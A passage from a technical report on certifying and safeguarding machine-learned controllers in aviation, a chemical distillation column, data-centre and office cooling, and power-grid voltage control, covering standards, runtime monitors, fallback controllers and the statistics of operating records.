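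Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues measured this effect in a 2022 ablation study, changing one part of the training at a time on simulated pendulum and spacecraft-docking tasks. They trained 880 agents with two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds for each combination of settings. Some agents trained without protection, while others trained behind one of four safety mechanisms, two that switched to a backup controller and two that adjusted the agent's commands. Some agents also lost reward during training for unsafe behaviour or for triggering the safety mechanism. Hamilton and colleagues then tested the agents with the protection on and off.

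Some agents came to depend on the protection, more commonly with PPO, which learns only from its most recent attempts, than with SAC, which reuses older experience. Penalising unsafe behaviour generally helped more than preventing it. Training without protection and subtracting reward for unsafe states worked best overall. Where training itself had to be safe, the best approach was to keep the protection on and penalise the agent each time the protection intervened.

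This agrees with the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, in which networks trained only on a filter's corrected commands issued unrecoverable commands as soon as the filter was removed. Both sets of experiments used small simulated problems, so the size of the effect in an aircraft is unknown. A developer can measure it by counting how often the filter intervenes and by testing the network in a simulator with the filter off.

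### Assuring the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on the network itself. Its concept paper, whose second issue came out in 2024, gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Guidance on more autonomous systems is to follow.

Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA's learning assurance adds a second V for collecting data, training a model and verifying it. Developers must document where the data came from, check that the data cover the intended operating conditions, test the model on independent data, and quantify how well it will generalise to new inputs. Finally, they freeze the model and show that converting it to run on the aircraft's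 computer has not made it worse.

With this evidence, a manufacturer can claim that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance under defined conditions. The claim covers the model's ordinary behaviour as well as the hazards a filter checks for. But EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B, because there is little operating experience with machine learning in aircraft and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

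An international committee is writing a similar standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE. The first issue applies only up to DAL C and excludes models that keep learning in service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the standard missed its planned publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on the changes needed for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore falls outside the standard, both because of how it learned and because it would likely need a stricter assurance level than DAL C.

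European rules are also unfinished. EASA's first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that, as of November 2025, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to add its general AI framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, the agency was still working toward requirements for each area, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

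The FAA has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network complies with existing rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function needs only a low design assurance level (DAL D). The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. Testers can presumably check the network's recommendations against the algorithm's, which is rarely possible for a learned controller when nobody knows the best action.

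The FAA's main concern is that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed system's properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input, and then show that the system meets them. This criticism seems fair, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. But the measurements the FAA wants depend on representative data, so an assessor would still need to know how the developers collected the data.

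Some researchers are trying to reach higher assurance levels. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a US report, applies an argument-based method called Overarching Properties to a learned system that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

Manufacturers can also combine learning assurance with a runtime monitor. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies this approach to an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a simple conventional controller steers. The analysis found that one set of training images covered normal runs down the runway but no cases in which the aircraft enters halfway along. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so the 3,000 successful runs needed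 to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand would take about 150 hours on one simulator.

The monitor that He and Schumann modelled on F3269 can switch between two networks that perform well in different conditions, and to an assured fallback if neither is good enough. It has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it must assess the networks from onboard signals. If those signals are wrong in the same way as the camera's estimate, the aircraft could leave the runway before the monitor switches to the fallback.

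## Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

Aviation's draft standard for machine learning does not cover reinforcement learning, but a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used it to control a distillation column since 2022. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The controller sets two valves on the column. The control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018.

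The plant did not need a safety certificate for the algorithm, because it does not rely on the algorithm to prevent accidents. Most of the published detail, including every figure for savings, comes from the companies themselves.

### Two valves and a trade-off

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. This one purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level because swings can spoil the product.

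The column takes its heat from steam and from waste heat recovered elsewhere in the plant. Waste heat costs nothing, but its supply is unstable. In Koul (2022), *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, a Yokogawa manager says that relying on waste heat can push the product out of specification, while relying on steam gives up the savings.

Plants normally automate such tasks with PID controllers, which set a valve according to the size of the gap between a measurement and its target, the gap's accumulation over time and its rate of change. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts the plant's response and adjusts the targets. The Yokkaichi staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional methods, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa case study based on interviews with them.

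Operators therefore adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, reports on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. His team chose this column because they did not want to replace PID or advanced control where those methods already worked well.

### Training and the engineers' checks

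FKDPP learned by trial and error in a simulator rather than on the real column. Engineers built the simulator from the plant's design information and operating data. The algorithm needed about 30 learning trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (Chemical Processing, 2023), an article by a Yokogawa vice president.

In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of a specification. A reward for this column might deduct points when the level strays from its target and for each tonne of steam used. The relative size of these deductions determines how much the controller will let the level vary to save a tonne of steam. The reward contains no term for any hazard unless the designers add one.

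Yokogawa (2022) describes two sets of checks on the trained controller. Engineers first ran it on past operating data to see whether its commands were stable and how it responded to problems in the record. They then gave it live data and checked whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team retrained it.

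For the next six months, operators read the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that normally control the plant. The team let the algorithm move the valves directly only after those six months.

Testing the controller in a simulator, on past data, and with operators who can reject its commands exposes different errors. Past data can show which command the controller would have chosen, but not how the column would have responded, because the recorded response followed an operator's command. With operators in the loop, the real column responds only to the commands they accept. The rejected commands may be the most dangerous, and only the simulator shows how the column would have responded to them.

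The companies also consulted Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety. A summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) divides machine learning quality into "quality in use", "external quality" and "internal quality". FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists a clarification of how the AI assessment relates to conventional hazard analysis.

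Companies apply these guidelines themselves. One manager from each company had sat on the committee that wrote them, so the project had expert advice but not the independent assessment that IEC 61508 requires for a safety function. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa executive says the industry needs third-party guidelines to regulate what suppliers can deliver.

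### From 35 days to routine use

The first live test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS Materials had asked for at least 30 days under the algorithm's control before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and the controller ran for 35 days, or 840 hours. The companies report no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time.

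Some operators were nervous. A member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The trial resumed after the shutdown and continued for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. On 30 March 2023, the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. The announcement (Yokogawa, 2023) reports 40% less steam and CO2 than under manual control. A footnote gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level.

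In *Smart control, real impact* (2025), Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues apply the 40% to the column's steam consumption, which could be a larger amount. They work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC. Neither account gives tonnes of steam or explains how the comparison allowed for differences in weather and production. A comparison with manual control also doesn't show how much a better conventional controller might have saved.

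The accounts differ on whether the model changed. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, but the case study says a new, more stable version started afterward, in April 2022. If the case study is right, the plant has since replaced the version that ran for 840 hours.

Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. In the case study, plant staff say that it works within 5% of the target level and that they would like to reach 2%. They are building a new model and can return to the current one if the new one fails.

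Yokogawa has also installed several FKDPP controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they run the unit that removes acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar progression from simulator to live control, which again relies on the plant's existing safety functions. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports that use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) has fallen by 10 to 15% since installation, and power use by about 5%.

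### Why the algorithm needs no SIL certificate

IEC 61511 (IEC 2016, amended 2017) is the process industry's version of IEC 61508. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running normally, from the safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down when normal control fails. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function in the safety instrumented system. FKDPP works in the basic process control system and performs no safety function, so no SIL applies to it.

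In exchange for this freedom, the owner can claim very little safety benefit from the control system. A protective function inside the ordinary control system may count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, according to a podcast by Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of one of the committees behind the standard. This limit applies to protection layers, which are safeguards that can stop an accident independently of the controller and of each other.

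Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can burst if the flow stops. The ordinary control system might turn the flame down to a minimum and sound an alarm so that an operator can act. If a pump failure stops the flow, the owner may claim a factor of ten for each response. If the flow controller causes the problem, the owner may claim only one response, and probably not the flame reduction, because that depends on the same flow sensor as the faulty controller.

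The owner of the distillation column therefore cannot count the learned controller as protection against its own mistakes. The owner can take credit for at most one other safeguard in the ordinary control system against those mistakes, and the rest of the risk reduction has to come from outside that system.

Separation also makes a learned controller easier to change. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives five reasons for separation, including fewer shared failures and more freedom to change the control system, which plants modify far more often than the safety system. ENEOS Materials can retrain its controller without repeating the assessment of its trips, as long as the new version does not trigger the trips more often than that assessment assumed.

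Several protections stayed in place when the algorithm took over:

- rule-based limits on the algorithm
- the existing DCS alarms and interlocks
- emergency shutdown devices and fire protection, which work alongside the DCS
- the operators' ability to stop the algorithm and return to ordinary DCS operation
- a planned response to malfunctions of the AI system

In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The companies do not name the individual trips or give their settings and SILs. They use the term "interlock", which Yokogawa defines in a footnote as a mechanism that prevents start-up until certain conditions hold. Such a mechanism would not stop a running column from overfilling, so a trip or an operator would have to do that.

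Conventional controllers could not control these two valves, so ordinary operation means operating them by hand. This fallback depends on the operators' skill, and they may have had little practice after four years of automatic control. Regular exercises without the algorithm would help maintain that skill.

The hardware that runs the algorithm is also changing. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP running on a separate station that exchanges data with the DCS. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI control as a standard function (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). The learned model now runs inside the controllers that handle the ordinary loops, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026).

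That is still on the control side of the boundary, so the move does not create a need for a SIL. The move matters more in a plant where one logic unit runs both the control and safety functions. In 2017, the 61508 Association said such designs were few and warned that they may need significant extra measures to keep the functions independent.

### How the controller affects the trip

An uncertified controller can still weaken the safety case if its failures make the safety trip act more often. HSE asks designers to consider how often failures of the ordinary control system will place such demands on the trip. Suppose the column has the same target as the pressure vessel, one serious accident in 10,000 years, or 10^-4 per year. The trip's permitted probability of failure on each demand is 10^-4 divided by the number of demands per year. If a learned controller raises the demands from 0.1 to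 one per year, that probability falls from 10^-3 to 10^-4.

| Demands per year | The trip may fail | Position on the SIL scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 time in 100 | Between SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 time in 1,000 | Between SIL 2 and SIL 3 |
| 1 | 1 time in 10,000 | Between SIL 3 and SIL 4 |

If the owner keeps the old trip, accidents become ten times as frequent, even though every certificate in the plant is still valid. TR 5469 covers such a controller under usage level C. The first row shows the opposite possibility, where a controller that keeps the column steadier than tired operators did would trigger the trip less often.

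Cutting a trip's probability of failure tenfold is expensive. For random hardware faults that only a test reveals, the average probability of failure is roughly the fault rate multiplied by half the time between tests. A trip that has one such fault every 500 years and is tested yearly has a probability of 0.002 × ½ = 10^-3. To reach 10^-4 by testing alone, the plant would have to test it about every five weeks. More frequent testing would not reduce systematic failures, such as a wrong setting.

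The owner could instead add an alarm and rely on an operator to respond. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, so the alarm would bring the trip's requirement back to 10^-3. The operator must have enough time to respond, and the alarm must not depend on the sensor that gave the controller a wrong reading. Tighter limits on the learned controller may be cheaper, because the controller would place fewer demands on the trip, but they may reduce the energy savings.

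If the trip faces more than one demand per year, the SIL scale for frequent demands applies. Its rate of dangerous failures must then stay below 10^-4 per year, or about 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour, which is near the strict end of SIL 3.

### What four years can show

The companies have not published a count of demands on the column's trips, before or after the change. A generous reading of "no model-related problems" is that the algorithm never caused a demand. If such demands arrive at random at a constant rate, operating for a time t without one supports an upper limit of about 3/t on their rate, at 95% confidence. This rule gives the following limits.

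| Time without a demand | Highest plausible rate of demands |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 per year |
| 1 year | 3 per year |
| 4 years | 0.75 per year |
| 30 years | 0.1 per year |

The 35-day test therefore provides almost no evidence about the demand rate. Even four years of operation cannot distinguish a controller that causes 0.1 demands per year from one that causes 0.7, and the second would need a trip seven times more reliable. An owner who assumes 0.1 is relying mainly on the limits around the algorithm, the simulator tests and the engineers' judgement. If the model changed in April 2022 or later, the current version also has a shorter operating record.

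The record is much stronger on routine performance. Four years of operation include every season several times, daily changes in the feed and several restarts, so if the controller often let the level drift, that would have been noticed by now. But the algorithm ran with limits in place and operators watching it, and the record reflects all three together. If a limit blocked a bad command, the column stayed steady and nobody would have reported a problem. The record therefore supports keeping the present arrangement much more than it supports loosening the limits.

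Plant engineers could learn more by counting events that are more frequent than trips, such as alarms, commands that reach a limit, and times when the level leaves its band. A rise in any of these after retraining would be an early warning. The counts are less informative about trip demands with unusual causes, such as a level sensor that sticks while the waste heat supply collapses, because such a failure might produce no near misses beforehand.

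Engineers can try such combinations in the simulator. About 30 learning trials can include only a limited range of them unless someone chooses the combinations deliberately, so the tests need to go well beyond the training. The results depend on whether the simulator models the column correctly far from normal operation, where engineers have the least plant data to check it against.

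## Learned control of cooling in buildings and data centres

By 2018, neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres, four years before the Yokkaichi column came under learned control. Other companies have since tried learned controllers on real cooling equipment, and one team published a detailed account of what went wrong.

### From recommendations to direct control

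A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool water) remove that heat. Google's first learned system, in 2016, only made recommendations. Its developers at Google and the AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break operating limits.

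Google (2016) reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the PUE overhead, which is all energy not used for computing, by 15%. If the overhead is 12 units for every 100 that the computers use, a 15% cut saves 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the building's total. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), later researchers criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The 40% figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings elsewhere.

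Google's operators complained that carrying out an earlier system's recommendations by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that sends commands directly to the cooling plant. At first it used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the plant had in the past, and after nine months it used about 30% less. The developers restricted it to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. It is unclear how many of Google's data centres use the controller today.

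### The control cycle

The controller repeats the same steps every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperature that would follow from different combinations of actions.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence.
4. It checks the rest against constraints set by the operators and selects the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
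5. The data centre's local control system checks that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Their description suggests that most of them could work even if the networks were wrong.

| Mechanism | Does it depend on the networks? |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Yes |
| Two-layer verification | The cloud check does where it uses predicted temperatures; the local check need not |
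| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | No, if it uses measured values |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | No |
| Smooth transfer during failover | No |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | No |
| Ordinary rules as a backup | No |
| Human override | No, but an operator has to notice the problem |

The local check is especially valuable because it can block a bad command before the plant responds, whereas monitoring detects a broken constraint only afterwards. The checks and the monitor are independent of the networks, but they could still fail together. A thermometer that reads too low could cause errors in the networks, both checks and the monitor, unless the local system has its own sensors.

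### Two buildings and 83 constraints

The most detailed evidence comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a building-equipment company, to control the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

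*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning, but not Google's data-centre controller, because it found no primary source that settles whether the controller qualifies. Luo and colleagues describe the core algorithms of the two systems as similar. Both predict the effects of possible actions and then filter those actions, so whether they count as reinforcement learning makes little difference to the safety argument.

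The engineers wrote 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint limits a command, such as the temperature setting of a chiller, so the software can guarantee it by never proposing a command outside the limit. An observation constraint limits a later sensor reading, which the software has to predict. For an upper limit u, it keeps an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction of ten neural networks, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and α was set to 1. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. The action passes if σ is 0.5°F but fails if σ is 1°F.

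This test treats disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty, so it does not detect a mistake they all share. In early versions of the model, the proposed actions often had no effect on the predictions. Trane's ordinary controller follows fixed rules, and many of its settings had hardly varied in the historical data. A network could therefore predict the plant's behaviour well without learning what the settings did, and ten such networks could make similar but wrong predictions about the effect of a new setting.

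Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing the model against a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when the building needs little cooling. Ordinary measures of prediction error had not revealed it. The researchers then reduced the model's inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained it only on data collected while the learned controller was running, because that data was more varied. They discarded roughly ten times as much data collected under the ordinary rules.

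### What the engineers had to fix

The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to list every constraint in advance. Some constraints conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Others were so tight that they prohibited actions the ordinary controller was already taking. The engineers found these errors during live operation and corrected them with Trane, but needed several attempts to get even this limited list right.

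The engineers also had to write a rule for how many chillers to run, because a chiller should not start or stop more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The learned controller controlled the other settings.

Disagreements between sensors caused subtler problems. In some cases, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F at the pipe, the highest temperature allowed there. If a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted. If the pipe's thermometer was the faulty one, the water was already too warm and the constraint check could not detect it.

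The plant returned to Trane's ordinary rules if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. It stayed on those rules until an operator switched the learned controller back on. This arrangement resembles the original Simplex design but lacks a proof that the fallback can recover from every state.

Each trial lasted three months. The two controllers alternated daily, and Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, excluding the first two hours after each change. This is a much fairer test than a comparison with past performance, especially as engineers had tuned the ordinary rules beforehand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it broke observation constraints about as often as the ordinary rules did. The savings were smaller in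 hot weather with high demand, when the equipment ran near full capacity and the controller had fewer choices.

### Later results in data centres

Meta has used reinforcement learning to set data-centre airflow in one pilot region since 2021, according to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Its engineers trained the controller in a physics-based simulator, which let them include conditions that the data centres had not yet experienced. On average, the controller cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. In 2024, the company was extending it to other existing data centres.

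Small adjustments can produce such savings. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so running it 7% slower cuts its energy use by about 20%.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that learned from historical records without a simulator. The operator of a commercial data centre in China was cautious and at first let the researchers control only four cooling units in each of two server rooms, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. During 2024 the controller ran for over 2,000 hours and improved the cooling units' energy efficiency by 14 to 21%, with no reported violation of a safety or operating limit.

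The lower part of that range is better supported. The results from 14 to 18% include comparisons within a single week in May, but the 20% and 21% results compare a few hours in May with one to two days in the autumn. The absolute savings were also modest. In one room, the cooling units' power fell from about 37 kW to 30 kW, while the servers used around 600 kW.

Zhan and colleagues penalised high temperatures in the training reward, which discourages violations but cannot rule them out. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that training a controller by imitation and then correcting its unsafe actions before they reach the plant produced far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward.

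### A language model in an office

In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to choose temperatures for seven heating and cooling units in an office in Yokohama. Every two hours, the model received sensor readings and workers' comfort ratings. The system queried it ten times for settings between 18 and 26°C and used the most common answer, because its answers had varied considerably in preliminary tests. People checked the settings for safety.

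The office used 48% less electricity than with a fixed setting of 23°C, and comfort scores improved by 26%, but the fixed setting was an easy baseline to beat. In the examples that Sawada and colleagues describe, GPT-4 mostly chose 19 or 20°C or switched units off, and a simple timer with a lower setting might have saved nearly as much. Another version, which also received a description of where people were sitting, saved only 35%, perhaps partly because the first version could switch off the heating near workers who had not sent a comfort rating.

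*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies published up to March 2026. Only four reached the pilot stage, two of them about the Yokohama office, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. No study let a language model handle a task such as emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown without human oversight.

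For any role beyond giving advice, Neubauer and colleagues call for enforced limits on commands, a fallback controller and independent devices that monitor the sensors. They found none of these safeguards in current prototypes. Many of the reviewed studies used GPT-4 or its close successors, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models would choose temperatures, but a better model would still need the safeguards.

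### What formal approval exists

Software that manages comfort and energy use generally needs no safety certificate. IEC 60730, the international standard for automatic electrical controls, sorts control functions into three classes. Safety must not depend on Class A functions, such as those of an ordinary room thermostat. Class B functions prevent unsafe operation of the equipment, and Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. A boiler's burner control, which shuts off the gas if the flame goes out, is in Class C.

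Fire alarm equipment has its own standards, including EN 54 in Europe and UL 864 in the United States. A learned controller can therefore request hotter water or less ventilation while the certified burner control and fire alarm operate separately from it, as the trips on the distillation column do.

Some buildings use the same fans and dampers for fresh air and for smoke control, so a learned controller that runs the ventilation can also affect fire safety. During a fire, the smoke-control system must be able to override every command from the learned controller. Engineers should test this override with the learned controller running, including when it repeatedly sends the opposite command.

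The EU's AI Act gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. A controller that only saves energy in a server room would normally fall outside the Act's high-risk class, but a hospital's cooling controller might fall within it if the operating theatres depend on the same cooling plant.

For most learned cooling controllers, approval is therefore the owner's decision. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the learned controller could act only after an operator had enabled it with a switch. The Chinese data centre's operator gave approval in stages, as it saw results from four units and then six.

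### Sound method or forgiving conditions?

The choice of method affects whether a controller stays within its limits. Zhan and colleagues compared several controllers on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Two of the other learning methods let the air supplied to the servers exceed the temperature limit, while theirs did not. Temperatures changed slowly under all the controllers, so slow change alone did not prevent violations.

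Because the consequences of mistakes were mild, the managers in the trials by Luo and colleagues tolerated small violations, and the engineers could correct badly written constraints after seeing their effects. The controller retrained every day and used 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, to try promising actions whose effects were uncertain. TR 5469 would not allow such experiments by a component that could affect a safety function.

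The operating record is also too short to support a strong safety claim. With 95% confidence, 2,000 hours without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 1.5 per 1,000 hours. That limit is 150 times the lowest dangerous failure rate that HSE lets an owner claim for an ordinary controller. Most violations in a server room would be harmless, so an operator can reasonably accept this evidence there.

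The Yokohama office changed temperature so gradually that a new setting every two hours was enough, but a server room can heat up much faster if its cooling stops. Suppose servers release 600 kW into a room that holds 2,000 cubic metres of air, or about 2,400 kg. Warming a kilogram of air by 1°C takes about 1 kJ, so if the air absorbed all the heat, it would warm by 15°C a minute. Walls and equipment absorb some of the heat and slow the rise, but a controller in the cloud that acts every five minutes could still respond too late. The local control system has to detect the failure and start backup cooling on its own.

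## Neural networks in power grid operation

Shutting down a power grid cuts off hospitals, water pumps and homes, so grid operators cannot treat a shutdown as a safe response when a learned controller fails. By contrast, operators can shut down a distillation column or return a chiller to its ordinary rules. Grid companies have nevertheless tested learned controllers on live data, and researchers have used grid problems to develop ways to prove limits on a neural network's worst-case behavior.

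### A system with no safe shutdown

Supply and demand on a grid must match continuously. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If the frequency falls far enough, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Voltage must also stay within a narrow band at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect.

Operators plan for failures with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single line, transformer or generator. Suppose three identical lines bring 900 MW to a city and each can carry 400 MW. Each line normally carries 300 MW, but if one fails, the other two must carry 450 MW each, which exceeds their limit. The rule therefore limits the total to 800 MW, even though the three lines could carry 1,200 MW together.

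Relays protect individual pieces of equipment. When a relay detects a short circuit from local measurements, it signals a circuit breaker within milliseconds to disconnect the line. Disconnection is a safe state for the line but may not be for the grid. At 900 MW, losing one of the city's three lines overloads the other two, and their relays may then disconnect them and black out the city. In August 2003, a cascade of failures cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

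The closest thing a grid has to a safe state is a set of operating points that balance supply and demand, stay within every limit and satisfy the N-1 rule. That set changes with demand, so if a controller freezes its last command, the grid can leave the set within an hour. In an emergency, automatic equipment can disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, but this only limits the harm. A learned grid controller therefore needs a fallback that keeps controlling the grid.

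Such a fallback often exists for voltage. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes the three levels of automatic voltage control that many grids use. Regulators at the generators respond within several seconds, and zone controllers within several minutes. An optimiser resets the targets every 15 minutes to several hours.

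### Grid Mind in Jiangsu

The best-documented control-room trial used a voltage-control agent from Grid Mind, a project at GEIRI North America, which is a research institute linked to State Grid, China's largest grid company. Diao, Wang and colleagues introduced the project in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained the first agent in a simulator and tested it on a standard 14-bus model in tens of thousands of scenarios.

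That test was easier than it sounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined it and found that the agent had learned two sets of voltage set-points that worked in every scenario. Even with every load at 120% of normal, the lowest voltage was about 1.01 per unit (1.0 is nominal), well above the lower limit of 0.95.

The Jiangsu trial was a harder test that used data from a real grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software that State Grid's Jiangsu company installed in its control centre in November 2019. The software covered the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants.

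Every five minutes, the control centre's energy management system produced a snapshot of the grid. The agent read the voltages and line flows and proposed a voltage set-point for each plant in under 20 milliseconds. The operators' usual power-flow program then calculated how the set-points would affect the grid. Training rewarded the agent for reducing transmission losses and penalized it for violating voltage or line limits.

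| 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| Snapshots collected | 7,249 |
| Snapshots for which the agent gave valid commands | 99.41% |
| Snapshots with voltage violations | 1,019 |
| Of these, fully corrected | 1,014 |
| Average reduction in transmission losses | 3.64% |

The agent probably did not move the generators itself. Diao and colleagues describe their results as numerical simulations in a real-time environment. The only closed-loop control they mention is a separate pilot that would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. *Grid Mind*, an undated page by one of the developers, presents the agent as support for grid operators. The 3.64% is therefore probably the saving that the power-flow program predicted.

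The test data also overstate the agent's performance. The developers made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. If copies of one snapshot could end up in both sets, the agent was trained on most of the snapshots used to test it. The snapshots also cover only about 60% of the five-minute intervals in those six weeks. If the missing intervals include times when the power-flow calculation failed, the results omit some of the hardest cases.

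The main safeguard was the power-flow program, which solves known equations and does not depend on the neural network. *Multi-Objective Real-Time Power Flow Control Method Using Soft Actor-Critic* (2022), a US patent on what appears to be the same method, includes separate blocks for verifying and executing control actions. The check matters because the agent could choose set-points between 0.9 and 1.1 per unit, a wider range than the permitted voltages of 0.97 to 1.07.

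In the published formulation, however, the limits apply only to the grid in its current state. Set-points could pass the power-flow check and still leave the grid outside its limits after a line failed, so a controller with real authority would also need an N-1 check. The developers also updated the agent twice a week, so the six-week record covers about a dozen versions. An assessor would do better to examine the power-flow check than to rely on that record, because the check stays the same after each update.

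### What followed

Later work used larger grids but still relied largely on simulation. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic* describes similar agents in an unnamed provincial control centre in East China. One agent corrected every voltage violation in about 3,000 test snapshots, using at most two rounds of commands. Another also reduced losses by about 1% on average.

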